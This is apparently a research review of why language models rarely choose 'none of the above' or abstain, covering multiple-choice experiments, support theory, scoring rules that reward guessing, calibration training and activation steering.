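The original runs give a rough baseline. On prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed 43% of the time, at least four agreed 67% of the time, and at least three about 85%. At those rates, a single run would match the most common answer on about 79% of prompts (0.43 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4). Agreement was higher in the other three areas, which supplied 44 of the 96 responses, so the baseline for all 96 is probably somewhat above 80%. With so few responses, 77% is not clearly different from that.

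Even this baseline may be too low. Models may be more likely to keep a listed option on prompts where they strongly favor one answer, and they also repeat their answers most reliably on those prompts.

The catch-all may also have taken more responses from some options than from others. In arms control, where the listed choices were to cooperate or not, the models chose the catch-all in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. If most of those responses would otherwise have been "cooperate", the remaining answers will lean too far toward "do not cooperate", and renormalizing them will not correct this. Checking this would require running the same prompts many times with and without the catch-all and comparing the ratio of "cooperate" to "do not cooperate".

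## Why do models undervalue "none of the above"?

A model may choose Sydney as Australia's capital over "none of the above" when Canberra isn't listed for several reasons. It may pick the best listed answer without assessing whether that answer is true. It may give too little weight to "none of the above" as an option that covers many unnamed cities. It may be biased against the phrase, or against its letter or position in the list. The other options may also change the score of "none of the above" for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. More than one of these explanations could be right, and much of the evidence fits several of them.

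### Picking the least wrong answer

Finding the most plausible answer is enough on an ordinary test. If models have learned only to do that, they should fail to choose "none of the above" when it is correct, even on questions they know well, and making them check each answer should help.

The fullest case for this view comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (a different team from the one that tested video models). They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which excludes most lucky guesses. They then asked the model whether each option was correct, one at a time, and in another test replaced the right answer with "none of the above". These are the results on MMLU without worked examples:

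| | Accepted the right answer | Rejected a wrong answer | Chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 70% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 42% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91% | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 60% |

Llama 3 70B always found the right answer to these questions, yet it accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they were shown alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may treat several options as correct and choose the one that seems most correct.

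Even a model that checks each answer instead of comparing them could miss the catch-all if its checks are too lenient. Judging by the table, lenient checks could account for much of the failure. GPT-4o rejected 73% of wrong answers. It would reject all three wrong answers on 39% of questions (0.73³) if its errors were independent, and on 73% if they all fell on the same questions. It chose the catch-all on 60%, which is between the two. The same is true of every other model except GPT-3.5, which chose the catch-all less often than independent errors would predict. The paper doesn't report whether the models missed the catch-all on the same questions where they accepted a wrong answer.

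Kadavath and colleagues' largest model seems to have had the opposite problem, since it could often identify wrong answers one at a time but did not use that ability when given the list of options.

Two further tests by Wang and colleagues are less convincing than they appear. In one, they took questions that the models had answered wrongly and asked the models for every option that might be correct. The models included the right answer 79% to 94% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models had ranked it just below their original choice. But Llama 3 70B included the right answer on 94% of the MMLU questions and its own original choice on only 72%. If the ranking were stable, it should have included its original choice at least as often. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many options the models selected, and a model that selected every option would have included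 the right answer every time.

The other test replaced the model's wrong choice with meaningless characters. The models then chose the right answer on an average of 47% of the MMLU questions and 40% of the questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, compared with 33% for guessing among the three remaining answers. The right answer was therefore often not the model's second choice.

A model that has calculated the answer to a mathematics question does not need to compare the options. This is consistent with the smaller losses that Tam and colleagues found in mathematics. Wang and colleagues left out questions that required such reasoning. Even after calculating the right number, however, some models in Song and colleagues' study recalculated when it was not among the options, until they got one that was. This happened in about 29% of the multiple-choice replies from Gemma and 14% of those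 from Llama.

The mathematics result also doesn't single out this explanation. Once a model has calculated 42, "none of the above" stands for one specific missing answer rather than a vague group of possibilities. We would therefore also expect smaller losses if the option's vagueness were the problem.

### Undervaluing a group of unnamed answers

People also give too little probability to a catch-all. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Its branches were reasons why a car might not start, such as a faulty ignition or fuel system, and the last was "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three major branches missing. This group should have assigned all the cases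 from those branches to "all other problems", but its estimate for that branch was higher than the first group's by only about half that amount.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three of the possible reasons for this. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which causes the remaining branches cover (ambiguity), or they may trust the tree's author to have listed the important ones (credibility). That trust can be reasonable. A language model that has seen many exams could likewise infer that the right answer is probably on the list, and this inference fails only when someone has deliberately removed the right answer.

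Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" seems less likely than "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although both cover the same deaths. Listing specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, reminds people of some they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent.

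In the theory, each description has a degree of support, written *s*, and its probability is its share of the total support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the support for a catch-all that covers B, C and D as

*s*(catch-all) = *w* × [*s*(B) + *s*(C) + *s*(D)]

where the weight *w* is usually below 1. Suppose two listed answers have support of 3 and 2, and the unlisted answers have a total of 5. The catch-all should get 5/10, or 0.50. If *w* is 0.5, its support is only 2.5 and its probability falls to 2.5/7.5, or 0.33. The listed answers rise from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.27.

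Brenner and Koehler also describe earlier work proposing that *w* falls as support for the answer being judged rises. Someone with a strong candidate in mind has less reason to go through the alternatives one by one. If models behave the same way, a tempting wrong answer should reduce confidence in the catch-all both by competing with it and by lowering its weight. Models do have more trouble with close alternatives, but competition alone could produce that result.

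In the nearest human parallel to a multiple-choice list, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995, *Probability Judgment in Medicine*) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
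| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"Everything else" is "none of the above" on the short list, plus the three added diagnoses on the long one. The figures for ectopic pregnancy are 100% minus the other figures. Naming the three diagnoses added 19 percentage points to "everything else", mostly from gastroenteritis. The ratio of gastroenteritis to ectopic pregnancy fell from about 1.6 to 1.1, so the physicians also violated IIA.

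A second experiment rules out a simple bias toward whichever outcome people are asked to judge. When four groups of physicians each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart-attack patient, the four averages summed to 164%. But when medical students judged only whether the patient would survive or die in the hospital, the two averages summed to 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the possibilities that a question names.

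Applied to models, this explanation predicts that naming some of the unlisted answers will raise the probability a model gives to the whole group. The effect should be strongest when the model is unsure. If a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia and Canberra isn't listed, it has one specific missing answer to consider rather than a vague group. This explanation alone therefore has difficulty accounting for the failures that Wang and colleagues found on questions the models always answered correctly.

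### When "A or B" gets less than A

*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) provides the best evidence that models undervalue options that combine several answers. It studies decision models that answer questions about images. When asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, the smallest model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When "upper left" and "bottom right" were combined into one option, the model gave that option a probability of 0.31 and chose "center". The combined option cannot be less likely than "upper left" alone, because it is true whenever "upper left" is.

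Researchers tested 1,050 questions with three to six options, from seven benchmarks, and joined randomly chosen options with the word "or" to make 3,427 merged options. On average, the smallest model assigned a merged option 11.5 percentage points less probability than the sum of its parts, an error called under-additivity. In 31% of cases, the merged option received at least 5 points less than its most probable part alone. The shortfall was about the same on questions the model originally got right (11.0 points) and wrong (12.2 points), so ignorance of the answer is not the cause.

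Noh and colleagues also measured how far the whole set of probabilities moved. They added up the original probabilities to match the new groups, then took the total variation distance between these sums and the model's actual answer. They call the result, in percentage points, the partition violation. They reduced it with a training method named CORE, which they applied to models of five sizes:

| Parameters | Average shortfall before training | Partition violation before | Partition violation after |
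|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 11.5 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| 2.2 billion | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| 4.5 billion | 9.3 | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| 8.4 billion | 8.7 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| 26 billion | 5.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 |

Ordinary training on correct answers did not fix the problem. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but the average shortfall grew slightly, to 12.3 points, and the partition violation rose to 19.3. This training makes the model more confident on each question separately, but doesn't require its answers to two versions of a question to agree.

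CORE adds that requirement by training on each question in its original form and with options reordered, merged, dropped or added. The targets for every version come from one set of probabilities, a weighted average of the untrained model's own answer (70%) and the correct label (30%). If the targets for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the target for "A or C" is 0.6. Dropping D means rescaling the other three so they sum to 1.

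Part of the improvement comes from training on regrouped questions, and the shared targets matter too. The best competing method trained on the same questions had a partition violation of 9.4, compared with 5.8 for CORE. The violation was 11.8 when Noh and colleagues built the targets from the correct label alone, but 5.5 when they used only the model's own answers. The model therefore didn't need to learn new facts about the images to become more consistent. About 2.4 of CORE's remaining 5.8 points come from the model's sensitivity to the order of the options.

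They chose CORE's settings using the same questions on which they evaluated it, which may make the results look better than they should. But CORE also reduced the violation to 8.3 when they trained the model on a different dataset. The improvement also carried over to wordings absent from training. The violation was below 7 with "either A or B" and "one of: A, B", and it fell from 17.9 to 11.7 with "A / B".

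The size of the error suggests that the models average the parts of a merged option instead of adding them. Suppose A has a probability of 0.60, B has 0.06 and the other options share 0.34. "A or B" should get 0.66. Noh and colleagues express each option's strength relative to those other options, so A's strength is 1.76 (0.60/0.34) and B's is 0.18. The geometric mean of the two is 0.56, which would give the merged option a probability of 0.36 (0.56/1.56), well below A's 0.60. The geometric mean predicted the merged options best in the three smallest models, and an ordinary average did best in the 8.4-billion-parameter model. The sum was the worst predictor in all four. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts, which also fits averaging.

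A model that undervalues "A or B" plausibly also undervalues "none of the above". Both options stand for groups of answers, and in support theory a group gets no more support when its members are unnamed than when they are listed. If this were also true of models, they would undervalue "none of the above" at least as much as "A or B".

However, Noh and colleagues tested only merged options that list their members, and averaging may not apply to an option that names no answer. "A or B" also contains a wrong answer whenever it contains the right one, which may make a model less likely to choose it, whereas "none of the above" contains neither. CORE might therefore help with "none of the above" or have no effect on it.

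It is also unclear how far the result extends to ordinary language models. Three versions of Qwen3-VL, which answer with a letter, had average shortfalls of 1.0, 7.4 and 5.8 points. Their partition violations were larger than those of the decision models, but much of this came from sensitivity to the order of the options.

### Bias against the wording, letter or position

A model may also be less likely to produce certain answers whatever the question is. In one form of this, called surface-form competition, different phrases for the same answer compete for probability, so a correct answer in an unusual phrase can get a low score. After the words "The capital of Australia is", people often write "Canberra" and almost never "none of the above". A program that scores the full text of each option will therefore give "none of the above" very little probability, even if Canberra isn't on the list.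 One correction is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, which removes the penalty for being rare.

Having the model answer with a letter avoids this competition but introduces selection bias, a preference for certain letters or positions. Noh and colleagues found that changing the order of the options shifted 23 to 25 percentage points of probability in the Qwen3-VL models, compared with about 6 in the decision models. A catch-all usually comes last, so a bias against the last letter would look like a bias against the catch-all.

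The simplest version of this explanation is a fixed penalty on the catch-all's log-odds. A penalty of 2 nats would lower its probability from 0.50 to 0.12 and from 0.90 to 0.55, but only from 0.99 to 0.93, so a model that was sure the right answer was missing would still choose the catch-all. Lowering 0.99 to 0.01 would take a penalty of about 9 nats, and a model with a penalty that large would hardly ever choose the catch-all. The video models gave the catch-all almost no probability on most questions but chose it on a fair number of others, which is hard to explain with one fixed penalty.

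A smaller penalty probably does play a part. Tam and colleagues' models chose the catch-all more or less often depending on its wording, and their training made Llama choose it more often whether it was right or wrong, as removing a penalty would. Worked examples can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues included examples in which "none of the above" was correct, GPT-3.5's rate on MMLU rose from 24% to 49% and Mixtral's from 25% to 40%, but Llama 2 13B's fell from 17% to 7%. The examples may have shown GPT-3.5 and Mixtral how the option works as well as making it seem more likely.

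The options' letters and positions seem to matter less than this. The catch-all's position explained little of Qwen3-VL's failure on the video questions. Wang and colleagues found large failures even on questions where the order of the original options made no difference, although adding the catch-all could still introduce a position bias. When Noh and colleagues sorted the options alphabetically, which removes order effects, the smallest model's partition violation fell only from 14.8 to 13.9.

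Wang and colleagues also tried removing "none of the above" from the list of options. They replaced the right answer with meaningless characters and told the models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on 33%, no more often than they had chosen "none of the above" when it was listed. Avoiding that option's letter and wording therefore didn't solve the problem, though the models may have been reluctant to write "no answer" too.

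### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

A language model reads all the options together, which is called joint encoding. Replacing one wrong answer with another equally wrong one could therefore change the probability of "none of the above", much as an unrelated news topic changed Jev's odds between two other answers.

The image models give some further evidence. With the options in alphabetical order, adding an option from another question still moved 4.1 points of probability among the original answers in the smallest model, and dropping one moved 5.5. In the 8.4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.7 and 11.7. The larger effect of dropping an option calls for some caution. If the dropped option had a probability of 0.98, the others shared only 0.02, and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns tiny differences into large ones.

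A model must also encode the options jointly to use a catch-all properly, because whether "none of the above" is correct depends on the other options. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, may have done well on the altered medical questions because it gave the phrase a high score regardless of the other options.

This makes joint encoding a weak explanation by itself. It can explain why the catch-all's probability might be wrong, but not why it is usually too low. The other biases could still act through joint encoding. For example, a plausible wrong answer might directly lower the catch-all's score as well as compete with it.

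### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All of these experiments need the probability of every option, both on questions that list the right answer and on questions that omit it. Otherwise, a change that makes the model choose "none of the above" more often on every question will look like an improvement.

An experimenter could test whether models fail to check answers by asking about each option separately, then presenting the same options in a list with "none of the above" added. If a model rejects every option separately but still avoids "none of the above" in the list, the problem arises when it sees the list, not because its checks are too lenient. Having the model write its verdict on each option before choosing would then show whether it can use those verdicts.

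One way to test whether models undervalue groups is to name some of a group's members. For example, "another city" could become "another city, such as Hobart, Darwin or Adelaide". None of these is the capital, so naming them doesn't reveal the answer, but support theory predicts that the longer option will receive more probability. A control version should name the same three cities in the question instead, in case merely mentioning them has an effect. Another test is to train a model with CORE on merged options only and see whether its estimates for "none of the above" also improve. If they do, the two errors probably have a common cause.

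A bias against the option "none of the above" itself should appear even when the question has no content. An experimenter could measure the option's log-odds on lists of meaningless words, correct its log-odds on real questions for any penalty found there, and see how much of the deficit remains. Replacing the phrase with an invented word that the instructions define as "every listed answer is false" would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the meaning. The option's letter and position should also be varied separately, for instance by labeling the last option A.

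A test for joint encoding should change the wrong answers while keeping their plausibility the same. The experimenter could have the model judge many wrong answers one at a time, then build several lists from answers that received nearly equal probabilities. If the probability of "none of the above" varies more between these lists than when the same list is repeated, that probability depends on something about the other options besides how plausible the model finds them.

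## Do training and scoring rules make abstention track confidence?

Models may also avoid "none of the above" and "I don't know" because developers train and test them in ways that reward answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular benchmarks do this by giving an abstention zero, the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores higher on average than an abstention. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods, so they tend to choose methods that produce models that guess.

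Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without listed options:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini had also been fairly good at choosing when to abstain. When it could abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered, but the 62 extra attempts per 100 questions under the new prompt added only about 6 right answers.

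Kalai and colleagues attribute wrong answers to next-word prediction as well as scoring. Learning to predict the next word produces errors on facts that appear just once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, because no pattern connects them to anything else. The paper also describes an incentive to guess but doesn't measure how much of today's guessing it explains. Measuring this requires comparing models before and after the training that makes them into assistants.

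### What training does to refusal

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, made such a comparison with simple addition problems. They gave each model two wrong answers and the instruction to reply only with A or B. A reply counted as a success if it pointed out that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum anyway. The table compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had further training:

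| Success when both options were wrong | Base model | After instruction tuning | After training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | | 16% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | | 39% |

Larger base models refused more often, as the two Qwen2.5 models show. Further training usually reduced refusal, but in DeepSeekMath, instruction tuning lowered it and preference training then raised it above its original level. On MMLU questions, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B did no worse than the base model. Size also helped some trained models, though not steadily. Llama 3.1 succeeded 0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 60% with 70 billion and 42.5% with 405 billion.

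The base models may not have been exercising better judgment. A base model that ignores both the instruction and the options and just writes the sum gets full marks. It would also do well on the control questions, where one of the two options was right. The trained models were doing what the prompt asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected to the wrong options by default, but did so 99% of the time when warned that the right answer might be missing. When Góral and colleagues offered random nouns such as "chair" and "apple" as answers to a sum, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one. The models are unlikely to have found either noun plausible, so these choices are evidence that they follow instructions, not that they were confident in their answers.

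Moon measured the effect of training on confidence more cleanly by comparing successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training raised the models' average confidence on MMLU questions by 9 percentage points relative to their accuracy. It barely changed their accuracy or their ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In these small models, then, preference training mostly made the probabilities more extreme, and rescaling them removed most of the resulting calibration error.

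### Stating the rule to frontier models

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. The idea is that if models guess because they treat guessing as the higher-scoring choice, telling them that it isn't should help.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. In the scores below, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention scores 0.

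| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

More abstention alone could not have produced these gains. Abstaining at random would remove right and wrong answers in proportion, which would pull a positive score toward 0. The scores rose, so the models must have withheld mostly wrong answers (unless the rule also improved the remaining answers). They evidently had some information about their own uncertainty that they did not use until the prompt stated the rule.

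All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored below 0, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. That is better for most users, but GPT-5's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy would drop by 7 points. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

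### Three conditions for obeying a threshold

A model that abstains more after being given a rule isn't necessarily following it. Moon sets out three conditions for following the rule. Abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the rule's threshold to its probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. Moon used short factual questions to test each condition on the four small open models at three training stages, for a total of 12 versions.

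To test the availability of the reply, Moon added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, average abstention jumped from 20% to 91%. The line worked even without any scoring rule, raising abstention from 4% to 54%. The threshold itself had almost no effect:

| Share of questions declined | Rule alone, 0.5 | Rule alone, 0.9 | With the added line, 0.5 | With the added line, 0.9 |
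|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and their rates barely changed either. Under the rule alone, the stricter threshold lowered average abstention. On 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% in the worst case, the models made choices that no fixed belief could jointly justify, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. It is hard to see why a stricter threshold should make a model more confident, even if stating a threshold could conceivably change what the model believes.

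The added line both names the abstention and restricts the form of the reply, but the naming seems to be what matters. Asking the model to keep its reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Telling it to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, without giving a threshold, raised abstention to 55%.

### Handing the model its probability

A model might fail to apply a threshold because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right. To rule this out, Moon gave the model that probability. The prompt contained the question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct (70%, for example) and the threshold. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

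A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. Moon measured how much less likely the models were to answer at the higher threshold when the chance was 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, where the right decision changes. He then subtracted the same difference for chances of 20%, 40% and 95%, where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small versions averaged 0.037.

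The score is somewhat harsh, because a model that responded smoothly to the probabilities instead of switching at the threshold could get as little as 0.22. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied number. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number but still hardly reacted to the threshold. When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. Part of the difficulty may therefore be applying the rule when a concrete answer is shown, much as a listed option seems to discourage abstention.

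Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, were better at applying a rule to a given number, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But the table above shows that neither changed its abstention much when it had to judge its own answers.

### Did the small models decline the right questions?

To check the condition about usable estimates, Moon compared the models' abstentions with the same number of abstentions chosen by P(True), the model's true-or-false judgment of its own answer. Under the rule alone, the models gave up about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have. This result was fragile, ranging from 29 fewer to 19 more across the versions and shrinking to about 1 more when Moon left out answers that had changed between prompts. With the "I abstain" line, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which questions to skip.

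Moon then had a program, instead of the model, decide when to abstain. The program corrected P(True) using questions with known answers, and gave the model's answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered by the model, with the added line | Accuracy | Answered under the program's rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
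| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The program necessarily answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. It scored clearly higher at 0.5, but probably because it answered more questions rather than picking better ones, since P(True) had shown no clear advantage when both methods answered the same number. The small models with the added line chose questions about as well as the program but declined far too many for a threshold of 0.5.

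The correction also has to suit the questions it is applied to. Moon fitted it on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At 0.75, the program scored worse on PopQA than a model that always abstained.

These findings cover models of up to 32 billion parameters. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the threshold, but larger models still don't follow it closely. Moon cites work by Kumaran and others in which GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

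### "If you are unsure" or "if none is correct"

The condition for abstaining matters even more when the right answer is missing from a list. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". A right answer would have earned 4 points, a wrong one cost 1 and an abstention scored 0. They looked at questions that each model had solved in every run while the right answer was still listed, and compared three instructions:

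| Still chose a wrong option | Scoring rule only | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Telling models to abstain when unsure helped little, and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. This makes sense when a model calculates that the answer is 42 but 42 is not an option. The model is not unsure, so the instruction doesn't apply. Telling it to abstain when no option is correct makes "ABSTAIN" a catch-all that covers this case.

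Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points hardly affected the results. GPT-5-mini's rate stayed between 12.8% and 13.2%. Kim and Jung take this as a sign that the failure does not depend on the size of the penalty, but it is weak evidence that models do not respond to penalties. With 4 points for a right answer, the three penalties put the threshold for answering at 11%, 20% and 33%, so a model should change its reply only if its confidence in its best option is between 11% and 33%. A model with almost no confidence in any option should abstain at all three thresholds, and one with high confidence in a wrong option should choose it at all three.

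Larger models also fail this way. Even with the most helpful instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. On a smaller set of MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini did so 42% of the time.

Kim and Jung do not report how often the models abstained under each instruction when the correct answer was among the options. The better instruction may have helped models detect that the answer was missing, or it may have made them more likely to abstain on any question. Training can have the second effect. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama, it chose "none of the above" more often, whether or not that option was correct.

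### Changing how the test is scored

*Check The Scoreboard* scored 31 models, including frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with six alternatives to plain accuracy. If models differ a lot in how well they judge their own knowledge, a scoring rule that rewards good judgment should change their ranking. Negative marking, which deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, left the ranking largely unchanged. So did confidence-based marking, in which the model picks one of three confidence levels.

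The GPT-5 models rarely abstained under negative marking, while Cohere's older Command-R+ often did. This difference does not show which model better estimates its own accuracy. Negative marking rarely makes abstaining worthwhile, so GPT-5's behavior is close to the best strategy. The models abstained more on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, than on easier tests, which suggests they can partly detect difficulty.

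Elimination scoring changed the ranking more. In one version, the model strikes out options as wrong, earning 1/(*N* − 1) points for each wrong one and losing a point if it strikes out the right one. If *p* is an option's probability of being right, striking it out gains (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1) − *p* points on average. This is positive when *p* is below 1/*N*, so on a four-option question a model should strike out every option below 25%. Its reply then gives some information about every option, while an abstention gives none. Llama 3.1 models tended not to strike options out. Smaller models, and those that don't reason before answering, were more likely to strike out the answer they chose under ordinary scoring.

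The scoring rule that best matched users' preferences between models lets a model retry until it answers correctly. It is a useful benchmark, but it measures how well models correct their answers after being told they are wrong, not whether they abstain when they should.

### Training the decision or training the confidence

Developers can train a model to follow confidence thresholds instead of relying on the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this directly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each training question came with a random threshold, worded as in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and the reward penalized wrong answers by an amount that matched the threshold. The model learned to decline more often, but its refusals didn't depend on the threshold, and it declined too much even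 when wrong answers carried no penalty.

Moon had similar trouble with OLMo 3 7B. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, it did answer more at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions at 0.75.

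Wu and colleagues' second method worked much better. They trained the model to state a probability *p* with its answer, and a program withheld the answer if *p* was below the threshold. Averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling, gives a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*². This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the rule rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately, and it still rewards being right more often. With a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating either 0.4 or 1.0 gives 0.40.

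The results below cover BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and the calibration error is a smoothed version of the ECE.

| | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BeyondAIME** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
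| Trained to state its confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| **SimpleQA** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained to state its confidence | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

A change in willingness cannot raise the ranking figure, so the model did get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The training covered only mathematics, but some of this ability carried over to factual questions. Calibration carried over less well. With a calibration error of 0.46 and an accuracy of 6%, the model still stated around 50% confidence on average, which is far too high.

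Training a model to state a corrected P(True) as its confidence does not always work. In two of Moon's three attempts with OLMo 3, the trained model gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its average confidence was much closer to its accuracy than before, but a number that hardly varies can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where, at a threshold of 0.75, a program that used the stated confidence did better than always abstaining.

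### Steering a model toward abstention

Altering a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt can also change abstention without retraining. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into many separate features, to find a few that were active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and a few that were active when it answered correctly. They then strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering features, mainly on questions where the abstention features were already active.

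One comparison adds a fixed bonus to the abstention option's score on every question. The bonus changes only the model's willingness to abstain, so comparing steering with it shows what steering adds beyond that.

| | UNK-VQA: answerable questions right | UNK-VQA: unanswerable questions declined | Pairs right: question doesn't fit the image | Pairs right: correct answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
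| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 53.4% | 24.6% |
| Fixed bonus | 31.2% | 43.3% | 39.6% | 37.5% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 30.2% |
| Confidence cutoff | 31.1% | 44.8% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

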